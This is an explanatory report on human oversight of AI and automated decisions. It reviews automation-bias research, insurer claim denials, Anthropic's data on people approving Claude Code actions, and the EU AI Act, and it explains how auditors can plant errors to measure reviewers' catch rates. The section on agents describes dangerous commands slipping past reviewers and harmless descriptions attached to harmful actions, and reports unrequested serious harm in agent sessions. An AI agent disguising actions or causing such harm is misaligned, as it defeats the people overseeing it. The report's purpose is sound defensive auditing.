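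In the editorial that Hall quotes, Clauser similarly warns that radiologists who are used to a good system might not notice when an update to the AI or the mammography machine changes the AI's performance. She recommends that each institution regularly test the AI on a separate set of cases representative of its own patients.

### Doctors with a chatbot

In a trial described by NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, 44 physicians diagnosed six invented patients and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers inserted serious errors into the answers that one group received. That group scored significantly lower, even though all the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI.

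A follow-up trial in 2026 tested whether better information would help. In the trial, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 trained physicians received six cases with advice from ChatGPT, and the advice for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light based on accuracy ratings from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

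This is some of the better evidence that an operator can improve supervision with few resources, though the interval includes a very small effect. The method also depends on the other models detecting the error. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a study in which nine model judges made the same mistakes so often that their votes were worth about two independent ones. If all three models behind the traffic light make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the light turns green on a wrong answer, and the physician has even less reason to doubt it.

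People also find it hard to tell when AI has misled them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after using AI. Accuracy improved for 65 of them and got worse for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the other students did, so they could tell that it had changed their minds but not reliably whether it had helped. Reviewers' own accounts of how carefully they check AI output are therefore weak evidence of how well they supervise it.

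Supervision also appears to help with AI-generated research. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) argues that human oversight makes AI-assisted social science reliable, based on 280 runs graded by three experts who didn't know how each run had been set up. A run failed if it approved or advanced research with a critical defect, so it counted as a success if the supervising researcher spotted a flaw and refused publication. This is a reasonable way to measure whether supervisors stop bad work, but a supervisor who refused everything would never fail. An operator would also need to know how much sound work supervisors stopped, which is w in the formula above.

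### Discrimination in hiring and lending

Gaudeul and colleagues, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether supervisors prevent discrimination. They first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do sums and play a game in which they could repay borrowed money. They used the results to train models that recommended whom to hire or lend to. The "generic" models took gender and nationality into account and favoured men and Germans, while the "fair" models did not use gender or nationality.

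The researchers then recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking. Each chose between two applicants 12 times, either alone or with advice from a fair or a generic model, and earned more if the chosen applicant did well. The researchers told those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Despite the warning, professionals given the generic model followed it as readily as others followed the fair one. Without AI, the professionals had favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair model, and with the generic model they favoured men. The generic model also led them to discriminate against Italians, while the fair model did not reduce bias by nationality.

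Yet they didn't follow either model closely. Even when a model rated one applicant much higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always taking the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues found algorithm aversion (an unwillingness to use a machine's advice) and no automation bias. But a model that people mostly ignored still changed whom they discriminated against, so a low rate of agreement with the AI doesn't prove that supervisors are filtering out its faults.

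Participants had a few euros at stake and chose between strangers doing sums, which leaves out most of what happens in a job interview. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, some of the causes seemed closer to real working life. These participants put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that nobody told them whether their decisions had been right.

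### Denials in 1.2 seconds

In real organisations, supervisors may not examine the case at all. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on internal documents from Cigna, a large US health insurer. Over two months in 2022, its doctors used a computer system to deny more than 300,000 payment requests on medical grounds, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The system let them deny requests without opening the patient's file.

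The reviews add up to about 100 hours of work. At three minutes per case, they would have taken 15,000 hours. One medical director denied roughly 60,000 claims in a month, which would take 20 hours at the average speed.

The reporting describes a program for denying certain claims in bulk. Such a program does not require machine learning, so the case is better evidence about human review than about AI. Cigna said it created the system to speed up approval of claims for certain routine screenings. Every denial formally had a human reviewer, so an auditor who checked only for a doctor's signature would have found one.

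Cigna's doctors also had time targets for ordinary reviews. A later article republished by PNHP, a US doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance, describes performance dashboards from early 2022 that allowed four minutes for a request to approve treatment in advance. Debby Day, a former medical director, recalled colleagues telling her they couldn't do the cases well in that time.

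### People who supervise agents

Software developers who use AI agents may be asked to approve hundreds of actions a day. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise its coding agent, Claude Code, which by default asked permission for each action. New users let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

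Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but the rise in interruptions doesn't show that experienced users catch more errors, because users who no longer get permission prompts have to interrupt to give any input. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

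Supervision was also less common on more complex tasks. Among customers who built their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Anthropic relied on Claude to classify the data and could not see any review outside its systems.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) comes closer to measuring how well approval works. Users approved 97% of permission prompts. This rate alone doesn't show whether they reviewed the prompts well, because if only one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, so they don't approve everything, though they may reject a plan because they dislike it as well as because it is dangerous.

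To measure errors directly, Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 professional testers and replace one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, an AI classifier that checks commands automatically, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

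The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, an even lower rate than for the other commands. Requiring both a person and the classifier to approve each command would therefore have raised the number blocked only from 937 to 943.

Anthropic sells the product and was justifying a change to its default settings. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a developer whose database might be deleted. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't work, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

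Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect the kind of work they did. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Laboratory and field results

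Supervisors in these experiments had trouble telling right outputs from wrong ones. Some accepted too many outputs, as the radiologists did, and others too few, as the hiring professionals did. Telling people to trust AI less would probably help the first group and hurt the second. A supervisor who accepts correct and wrong outputs at the same rate isn't telling them apart, whether that rate is 90% or 50%.

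People also miss errors in human work. In controlled trials cited in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, scientific reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers had inserted into manuscripts, and training made little difference. If an operator replaces an AI system with human work and human review, errors may still get through.

Participants in the laboratory studies saw far more errors than most working systems produce. Suggestions were wrong on 30% of the later scans in the first mammography experiment, on 47% in the second, and on half of the cases in the traffic-light trial. Seeing that many errors may make participants more suspicious than real supervisors, in which case real supervision would be worse than the experiments suggest. It could also be better, because real supervisors often know their system's weaknesses, can ask a colleague, and are held accountable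 for mistakes.

Field data don't yet show which effect is larger. Cigna's records show how long doctors took but not how many denials were wrong, and figures on approvals and interruptions don't show how many of those decisions were wrong either. The testers' results suggest that catch rates fall with long exposure to harmless prompts, but even those results came from a paid study. The best evidence would be records of known errors in ordinary work, which few organisations collect.

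### Ben Green's argument and the replies

Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that rules requiring supervision can do harm. Of the 41 policies he examined, some restrict decisions made entirely by machine, others require that officials be able to override the machine, and others require officials' involvement to be "meaningful". All of them depend on people being able to supervise algorithms effectively, which Green thinks the evidence contradicts.

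He then argues that an ineffective safeguard is worse than none if it persuades people to accept a bad system. In Eric Loomis's case in 2016, for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing as long as the scores did not determine the sentence. The judge's discretion made it easier to accept a tool with known problems. Such rules also let the agency and the vendor blame a bad decision on the official who approved it, although that person didn't choose the tool and had little power to fix it.

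Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the supervision they propose works. The public would then review and approve the plan before the agency could use the system. His claim that promising human supervision lends legitimacy to flawed systems is an interpretation of policies and court cases. He doesn't measure how many of these systems would have been stopped without that promise.

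One reply is that supervision works under the right conditions. Green himself discusses a counter-example from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who answer calls about possible child abuse see a risk score. When a technical fault produced some wrong scores, staff were less likely to follow those than the correct ones. They could compare the score with other information about the family, and they were free to disagree with it. Cigna's doctors, by contrast, could sign without opening the file.

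The economist Walter (2023) accepts that people are often unreliable monitors, and concludes that operators should use them only where evidence shows that they prevent harm in that specific case. The Parliament Magazine published a call for the EU's AI Act to require tests of whether supervisors prevent harm. Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that supervisors can stay aware of automation bias, but it sets no minimum for the share of errors they must catch. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), warns that adding a person doesn't by itself improve outcomes and shouldn't be used to deflect accountability.

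The other reply is that accuracy isn't the only purpose of supervision. Someone who loses a benefit may have a right to explain her circumstances to a person who can change the decision, even if such people make no fewer mistakes than the machine. She may also know a fact that isn't in the data, for example that the income on record belongs to someone else with the same name. This is a good argument for appeals, but a weaker one for having an official approve every decision, since an official who signs in a hurry doesn't listen to the person affected.

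Appeals can't replace checks on accuracy either, because many people never appeal. Suppose an agency refuses 10,000 applications, 200 people appeal and 100 of them win. The appeals corrected 100 decisions, but they don't show how many of the 9,800 refusals that nobody appealed were wrong.

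## How an auditor tests human supervision

An auditor can plant known errors among real cases and count how many the reviewers catch. That way, the auditor doesn't have to wait for appeals to find out how many wrong decisions get past reviewers. The auditor first needs criteria for what reviewers should be able to do, and the law sets some of these.

### What the rules ask of supervisors

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, one of the requirements the EU has postponed, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can supervise them effectively. The article lists what supervisors must be able to do (European Commission, *Article 14*), and an auditor can turn each item into a test.

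| Ability | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and detect anomalies | Plant errors of the kinds the system is known to make |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Have staff decide some cases before the AI's suggestion appears, and compare |
| Interpret the output correctly | Ask staff what a score of 0.7 means and what would change it |
| Disregard, override or reverse an output | Override a test case and follow it to the final decision |
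| Interrupt the system and bring it to a safe halt | Run a stop drill |

The Act requires only that a system *enable* people to do these things, so a provider that supplies a good override function could comply even if nobody uses it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign supervision to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

For remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd, Article 14 also requires two people to confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. If each person independently misses 40% of false matches, both will miss 16% of them. If the second person can see the first one's answer and tends to agree with it, the figure will be closer to 40%. The auditor therefore checks that the screen hides the first answer from the second person.

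Under data protection law, it matters whether a person was really involved in a particular decision. According to *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (ICO, 2026), draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, a reviewer should be trained to understand the system, consider the relevant data, and have the authority to change the outcome before it takes effect. This applies to every decision, so occasional spot checks aren't enough, and the organisation should keep a record of how the person was involved. The guidance isn't final, and in November 2026 ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. Many employers would probably fail this test. Keystone Law (2026) quotes the regulator's finding, after talking to 30 employers, that many of those with automated recruitment are likely relying on decisions made without meaningful human involvement.

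In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 after finding a "complete absence of human intervention" in decisions to block drivers suspected of fraud or with low ratings, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case. Uber disputes part of this and says it never automated permanent deactivations, according to a news report carried by Euronext. A record of who reviewed each deactivation, when, and what they looked at would be the obvious evidence on that point.

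Of these texts, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), which the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) wrote for EU institutions, comes closest to a list of tests. It includes planted anomalies, workload limits and the power to halt a system. The EDPS intends it for self-assessment, not as a formal test of compliance. None of these texts sets a pass mark, so the operator has to choose and defend one, as it does with the acceptable range for drift.

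### Evidence from weakest to strongest

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Written procedure | The operator designed a control | Whether anyone follows it |
| Training record | Staff attended a course | Whether they can apply it |
| Interview | How staff understand their role and what gets in their way | How many errors they miss |
| Override log | How often and how fast staff disagreed with the system | Whether they were right |
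| Observed work | Whether staff open the file and check other information | What they do when nobody is watching |
| Seeded errors | The share of known errors that staff catch | How they handle errors unlike the seeds |
| Outcomes with and without review | Whether review reduces errors | Why it does or doesn't |

GAO based its top rating for supervision at CISA on documents and interviews, the kinds of evidence in the first three rows of the table. An auditor still needs this weaker evidence because a catch rate of 30% doesn't show why people missed the other 70%. An interview may reveal, for example, that the relevant document opens in a separate program that takes a minute to load.

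Interviews are more useful when the answers can be checked. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), suggests finding out whether reviewers know how often the algorithm makes mistakes and which groups it flags most. If the system is wrong in 5% of cases and most reviewers think it is wrong in fewer than 1%, the auditor has learned that most reviewers underestimate its error rate, which an attendance list would not show.

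### Why an override rate proves little

Suppose software at a benefits office recommends granting or refusing each application, and staff review every recommendation. In 1,000 cases the software makes 50 errors. Two teams each override 40 recommendations.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 10 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
| Correct recommendations overridden | 30 of 950 | 5 of 950 |
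| Catch rate | 20% | 70% |
| Wrongful-override rate | 3.2% | 0.5% |
| Errors after review | 70 | 20 |

The *catch rate* is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers override, and the *wrongful-override rate* is the share of correct outputs they override. Both teams override 4% of outputs, but Team A raises the number of errors from 50 to 70, while Team B reduces it to 20.

Agreement rates have the same problem. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, according to EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). If such a system were wrong 5% of the time, the 5% of recommendations that officers rejected could include all of its errors or none of them. The Dutch draft sensibly treats the override rate as a starting point for further investigation.

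The auditor can ask an expert to re-read the 40 overridden cases in the log without telling them which answer came from the software. Review changes an outcome only when someone overrides a recommendation, so these 40 cases are enough to show whether a team removed more errors than it added. At six minutes a case, this takes four hours. A randomised comparison, in which half the cases skip review, would need about 2,200 cases in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in errors from 5% to 7%. It would also let errors in the unreviewed cases affect people.

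Re-reading the overrides doesn't reveal the catch rate, because the missed errors are among the other 960 cases. The operator needs that rate to know what would happen if the software got worse. With an error rate e, a catch rate c and a wrongful-override rate w, review reduces errors only when

e > w/(w + c)

For Team A the limit is 13.6%, so its review does harm unless the software is wrong in more than about one case in seven. For Team B the limit is 0.7%. An operator can use the same quantities to choose a pass mark. Suppose the software is wrong in 5% of cases, reviewers spoil 0.5% of correct outputs, and the office wants at most 2% errors after review. The reviewers then have to catch about 70% of the wrong outputs.

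### Sensitivity and bias

Reviewers can catch more errors by getting better at telling right from wrong, or just by overriding more often. *Signal detection theory*, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, separates the two. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the formulas, in which H is the catch rate, F is the wrongful-override rate, and Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a standard bell curve:

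sensitivity d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

criterion = −½ × [Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(F)]

A sensitivity of zero means reviewers override right and wrong outputs equally often. Team A's sensitivity is about 1.0 and Team B's is about 3.1. The *criterion* measures bias, which is how much evidence of a problem reviewers want before they override an output. A lower criterion means they override more readily.

Suppose another team catches 60% of errors and wrongly overrides 1% of correct outputs. Its manager sends a memo to ask for more vigilance, and the rates rise to 80% and 4%. Sensitivity is 2.6 both before and after the memo, while the criterion has fallen from 1.0 to 0.5. The reviewers now override more readily but are no better at telling errors from correct outputs. With 50 errors in 1,000 cases, the total of missed errors and wrongful overrides rises from about 30 to 48. That may still be worthwhile if a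 missed error does far more harm than a wrongful override.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies language models as supervisors, points out that a supervisor's accuracy can change for either reason, and that the two reasons require opposite responses. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found that the way an AI system presents its advice can shift people's criterion without a visible change in their accuracy or their agreement with the AI, and that experts were affected too. An auditor who compares two screen designs should therefore report both rates for each.

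The formulas fail if a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, which often happens in small tests. A standard correction adds half a case to the count of overrides and one to the total, so 29 errors caught out of 29 becomes 29.5/30, or 98.3%.

### Planting errors among real cases

*Threat image projection* is a well-established way to test airport security screeners, who look for rare problems. It inserts a realistic fake weapon or bomb into the X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells the screener whether they caught it. EDPS recommends the technique as a model for keeping supervisors of automated decisions alert. The Dutch draft describes a similar test called "mystery shopping", in which the organisation gives reviewers misleading data or outputs that they should reject.

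At the benefits office, a seeded-error test could work as follows.

1. The auditor and the operator agree on the pass mark, the number of seeds and the kinds of error, and write them down before anyone sees a result.
2. The auditor takes closed cases whose correct outcome is known, removes the applicants' identities, and attaches a wrong recommendation to each. Two experts separately confirm that it is wrong and that a reviewer could tell from the information available.
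3. The auditor prepares a second set of cases with correct recommendations, to measure wrongful overrides.
4. Software inserts both sets at random times across reviewers, shifts and busy periods. Only two or three people know which cases they are.
5. The system records each reviewer's decision, the time taken and the documents opened, and holds every planted case before it can take effect.
6. The auditor calculates both rates, then goes through the missed seeds with the reviewers.

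The last step helps the operator decide what to fix. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes whether the relevant clue was available in time from whether the person noticed it. A reviewer who saw the clue but didn't know what it meant may need training rather than a bigger screen, but training won't help if the screen never showed the clue.

Instant feedback, as in airports, keeps people alert and teaches them, but they also learn how often planted errors appear and what they look like. To keep this from affecting the measurement, an auditor can withhold feedback until the end of the test. An operator that plants errors all year for training can give feedback immediately.

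### How many seeds

If reviewers catch 90% of errors, they will catch all of n independent seeds with probability 0.9ⁿ. This falls below 5% at n = 29, since 0.9²⁹ = 4.7%. If they catch all 29 seeds, the auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the catch rate is above 90%. If the plan allows one miss, the condition becomes

0.9ⁿ + n × 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 5%

which takes 46 seeds. Allowing two misses takes 61.

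The auditor has to choose the plan in advance. If they plan for 29 seeds but add another 17 after one miss, in the hope of a pass at 46, the chance of passing a team with a true catch rate of exactly 90% rises from about 5% to 7%.

Good reviewers also often fail under these plans. A team that catches 95% of errors has only a 23% chance of catching all 29 seeds, so failing the test doesn't show that a team's catch rate is below 90%. Reporting an estimated catch rate with its margin of error is fairer. If reviewers catch 42 of 60 seeds, the estimate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 58% to 82%.

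A team's result measures its average performance on the shifts tested. If one of ten reviewers works nights and approves everything, a test that plants errors only during the day will miss the problem. Judging each reviewer to the same standard would take 29 planted errors per person.

### Realism and rarity

Reviewers will catch seeded errors that are too obvious, such as a refusal on the grounds that the applicant is 200 years old. The system's past errors are more realistic, but they too may be easier to catch than average because somebody has already noticed them. The auditor can find harder ones by having experts re-read a random sample of decisions that reviewers accepted, both grants and refusals. To check for giveaways such as an odd reference number, the auditor can ask someone who isn't being tested to pick out the seeds from a mix of seeds and real cases.

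Seeds also have to be rare. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives a rule for when a reviewer should override. If correct choices bring no extra reward, the evidence should be at least β times as likely for a wrong output as for a correct one, where

β = (share of correct outputs ÷ share of wrong outputs) × (cost of a wrongful override ÷ cost of a miss)

If 5% of cases are wrong and a missed error does five times as much harm as a needless override, β, the likelihood ratio above which a reviewer should override, is 19 × 0.2 = 3.8. If half the cases in a test are wrong, β drops to 0.2. A sensible reviewer would then override on evidence too weak to justify an override at work, so the test would overstate their usual catch rate.

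Adding one seeded error per 50 cases raises the benefits office's error rate only from 5% to about 7%. A reviewer who handles 50 cases a day would see one seed a day, so a team of ten would complete a 60-seed test in six working days. Testing each reviewer with 29 seeds would take about six weeks. If the software is wrong only once in 500 cases, the same seeding rate makes errors eleven times as common, which will probably make reviewers more alert than usual. The auditor can seed less often over a longer period, or use two different rates and check whether the catch rate falls when seeds are rarer.

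### Protecting staff and the public

A planted refusal must never reach a real applicant. It is safest to use invented applicants whose reference numbers the payment software rejects. Reviewers may write to an applicant for more information, so each invented applicant needs an address that the auditor controls. At the end of each day, someone accounts for every planted refusal, and the test stops if one is missing.

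The EDPS advises planting anomalies only where this doesn't impair operators' work or affect individuals, which rules out some live tests. A nurse responding to a fake emergency isn't available for a real one, so a hospital should use a simulation or stored cases outside working shifts.

Staff should know that the operator plants errors, but not when. A signed consent form means little because they can't easily refuse their employer. Consulting them or their representatives about how managers will use the results matters more. Reporting results by team and ruling out discipline for missed planted errors makes staff less likely to hide mistakes or spend their time looking for the planted ones.

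### Workload

The auditor first has to establish how long a proper check takes. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens notes that no ideal time suits every decision, and its draft suggests going through the process several times with reviewers. At the benefits office, the auditor might ask experienced staff to check 20 stored cases without time pressure, and find that the median check takes six minutes.

The office has eight reviewers who each spend six hours a day on reviews, or 2,880 minutes in total. At six minutes per case, that is enough for 480 cases, but the software sends 1,200, which leaves 2.4 minutes for each. To check them all properly, the office would need 20 reviewers or a way to send them fewer cases. This calculation should include only the hours reviewers spend on reviews. The EDPS checklist recommends a maximum workload for each shift and no other tasks during supervision.

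An average can hide the worst periods, so the auditor also looks at decision times in the log. If the necessary documents take 40 seconds to open, a reviewer who decided in ten seconds didn't read them. This check would have exposed Cigna's denials. A slow decision doesn't prove that the reviewer was careful, because they may have left the file open while doing something else. The auditor can compare catch rates for seeds planted in quiet and busy hours to find out whether the pressure affects the results.

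### Authority to override

A reviewer may have the authority to override the system but not know how. In one of the Dutch draft's examples, a manager sees that an alert about poor performance concerns the wrong employee, but has never learned how to correct the system. Reviewers may also be afraid to intervene. When Polish job centres introduced a program to sort unemployed people into categories, a trainer warned staff against correcting it because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. Staff rarely overrode the program. According to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

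The auditor can compare the steps needed to accept a recommendation with those needed to override it. If accepting takes one click and overriding takes a four-minute form and a supervisor's signature, a tired reviewer has a good reason to accept. The auditor then overrides a test case from an ordinary reviewer's account and checks that the change is kept at each later stage. They can also trace 30 real overrides to the letters that applicants received. If two of the letters still contain the software's answer, the office has a technical fault that careful reviewing can't fix.

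### Stop drills

Article 14 calls for a stop button or similar procedure that halts a system in a safe state. The EDPS checklist adds that operators should be able to halt the whole system when they suspect a systemic problem, without risk of reprisal. An auditor can inspect the button quickly but needs a drill to find out whether people would use it in time.

Suppose the benefits software processes 600 applications an hour, and during a drill a test copy begins refusing everyone with a hyphenated surname. A reviewer notices the pattern after 20 minutes and spends 45 minutes finding a manager with the authority to stop the software, which takes the manager another ten minutes. By then it has processed 750 applications, all of which staff would have to check again. If the reviewer could stop it herself in the same ten minutes, the number would fall to 300. The auditor should also run the drill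 when the usual manager is on leave.

Stopping the software doesn't necessarily make things safe, because refusals may already be waiting in the print queue and a second server may keep running. For the benefits office, a safe state might mean that existing payments continue and new applications wait for staff. Eight people can't handle 600 applications an hour by hand, so the plan also has to specify which applicants come first. The operator should repeat the drill after a major update or a change of staff, because the people who knew the procedure may have left.

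### Whether overrides lead to corrections

If reviewers correct the same mistake every week, the operator is paying them to make up for a fault it could fix. The auditor groups the overrides by reason and checks whether the operator has dealt with the most common ones. Suppose staff overrode 60 recommendations in a quarter because the software misread foreign payslips. The auditor looks for a report to the developers, a change to the software and a later fall in overrides for misread payslips. If overrides fall but the software hasn't changed, it may only mean that reviewers have given up correcting the mistake.

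Retraining a model directly on overrides is risky. Three-quarters of Team A's overrides were wrong, so a model trained on them would learn more errors than corrections. An expert should check a sample before the developers train on any of them. EDPS also recommends reassessing supervision whenever the system is updated, since a change in its logic can make reviewers' training obsolete. The auditor can reassess supervision by planting examples of the new version's typical errors.

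### Agents that ask for permission

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that the usual models of supervision assume that a system hands its output to a person. But an agent takes actions itself, often many times an hour, and may ask someone to approve each one. The UK regulator has warned that companies remain responsible for protecting personal data even when their AI acts autonomously (Hodge, 2026, *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO*).

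The log should contain the exact action, the description the person saw, how long the description was on the screen, who approved the action and what happened next. The description can differ from the action, as when a request reads "tidy up temporary files" but the command deletes a whole project. The log also has to mark actions that went ahead under a standing permission, because otherwise they look individually approved.

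The auditor plants several kinds of request in a copy of the working environment:

- a plainly dangerous command, such as deleting a customer database
- a harmless description attached to a harmful action
- a routine action with one wrong detail, such as a refund of $5,000 instead of $50
- a series of small steps that do harm only in combination

Some seeds should come late in long sessions, because the testers in Anthropic's study caught far fewer dangerous commands after many prompts.

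An auditor can calculate whether people have time to check every approval request. If an agent makes 300 requests a day and each takes 45 seconds to check properly, checking them all takes 3 hours 45 minutes. A developer with half an hour to spare can check 40. The operator could let the agent carry out easily reversible actions without asking and block those it should never take. If that leaves 30 requests a day, checking them takes less than 23 minutes. The auditor then also plants dangerous actions among those that no longer need approval, to test whether the sorting rule lets them through. Where the actions are significant decisions about people, such as rejecting job applicants, the unreviewed ones would count as solely automated under the ICO's draft, and the safeguards for such decisions would apply.

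Some operators have people watch the agent and step in when something looks wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that these people need a signal that distinguishes bad actions from unusual ones. The auditor can test the signal on 20 harmful actions that look ordinary and 20 harmless ones that look strange. If it flags 4 of the harmful actions and 18 of the harmless ones, it is detecting unusual actions rather than harmful ones and will mostly waste the supervisor's attention.

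### When people know about the audit

People probably work more carefully when they know an auditor is there, so a bad result on any of these tests is more convincing than a good one. If reviewers miss half the seeded cases while they know they are being watched, they are unlikely to do better in an ordinary week.

To estimate how much an audit changes reviewers' behaviour, the auditor can use records made before the audit was announced, provided the operator couldn't have edited them since. If the median review took 50 seconds in the month before the announcement and 110 seconds in the month after, the test measured reviewers working more slowly than usual. Experts can also re-read old decisions to find the software's real errors and count how many the reviewers caught. At a 5% error rate, they would need to re-read 1,000 cases to find about 50 errors, which takes some 100 hours. If reviewers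 caught 35% of those errors and 80% of the errors planted for the test, either the audit changed their behaviour or the planted errors were too easy to spot, and the auditor should report both figures.

Monitoring reviewers can also weaken their supervision. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that it can make some reviewers less willing to question the algorithm. Other reviewers may override anything doubtful to avoid missing a seeded error. This raises both the catch rate and the wrongful-override rate, which is another reason to measure them together.

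Planting errors throughout the year reduces the difference between audited and ordinary work, because reviewers can never be sure that a case is real. It may also make reviewers more careful all year, as airports hope it will with their screeners. But a catch rate measured this way applies only while the operator keeps planting errors, so the auditor should check at the next visit that this hasn't stopped.

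## What audits have found and what limits them

Public auditors in the Netherlands and the United States have examined many AI systems in use. The auditors have mostly checked documents, responsibilities and controls, and have seldom measured how often a system or its human reviewers make mistakes.

### Nine Dutch algorithms and the follow-up

The Dutch government had no basic requirements for algorithms, so the Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines how the government spends money and carries out policy, drew up its own framework of criteria in 2021 after consulting many public bodies. It then chose nine algorithms in current use, favoring those with a large effect on people and a high risk of irresponsible use. The table combines results from the Court's report, *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), and its announcement, *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds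 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022).

| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Driver testing office | Decides whether someone is medically fit to drive | Met all requirements |
| Judicial collection agency | Matches traffic fines to vehicle registrations | Met all requirements |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Checks benefit payments | Met all requirements |
| Police | Forecasts where and when incidents are likely | No check for bias |
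| Migration directorate | Checks whether a foreign national has already registered | Outsourced without agreeing who was responsible for what |
| National Office for Identity Data | Assesses passport photographs | The same, and no way to verify the results independently |
| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Assesses businesses for COVID-19 support | Weak IT controls |
| Benefits department of the tax administration | Awards housing benefit | Weak IT controls |
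| Social Insurance Bank | Assesses state pension applications | Weak IT controls |

Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. This is a security risk and makes a later audit harder. If anyone can change a cut-off without leaving a trace, an auditor who finds more errors can't easily tell drift from tampering.

The Court of Audit picked risky systems, so its two-thirds failure rate can't be applied to Dutch government algorithms as a whole. It also warned against simply switching algorithms off. The Social Insurance Bank had stopped using one that assessed applications for personal budgets, which left staff with more manual work and fewer warnings of possible misuse. The state secretary for digitisation acted on the findings at once, but the Court of Audit called the responses of the police and the migration service particularly worrying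 because they seemed at odds with her intentions.

For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations about their AI. They listed 433 systems they used or had used, 167 of them experimental. For more than half of the systems, the organisations said they had not weighed the opportunities against the risks. The Court of Audit also found that organisations had an incentive to classify systems as low risk, so an auditor should classify a sample independently before relying on such labels.

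The nine algorithms audited in 2022 did not include Oxrec, a tool that was making serious errors at the time. The Dutch probation service used it to help assess the risk of reoffending in some 44,000 cases a year, and judges used the resulting reports in decisions on sentences and early release. Justice ministry inspectors found that the formulas for convicted people and for suspects had been swapped since 2018, according to DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026). The tool also left out serious psychological problems and relied on old data about Swedish prisoners. In most cases it underestimated the risk. The service has stopped using it.

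An auditor could easily have checked for the swap by calculating the score by hand for one convicted person and one suspect, then comparing both with the software's output. Drift monitoring might never have found it, because a baseline recorded after the swap would contain the same error. Researchers had warned the ministry in 2020 about a different problem, that Oxrec's use of postcodes could lead to indirect ethnic profiling. DutchNews.nl reports an error rate of 20%, which is hard to interpret because even a correctly programmed risk tool is wrong about many people.

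### Ten AI uses at the Pentagon

On 14 October 2026 GAO published report GAO-27-107837 on how the US Department of Defense applies its own guidance on responsible AI. The request came from a Senate report on the defence budget bill. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department between June and August 2025 and asked each about one AI use. The uses included automatic target recognition and AI agents. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* gives the main answers:

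- Seven respondents said the system's outputs would be continuously monitored after deployment, and three did not know.
- Six said their offices had identified operational risks, and four said they had not.
- Four said that none of the requirements for their system matched the department's responsible AI principles.
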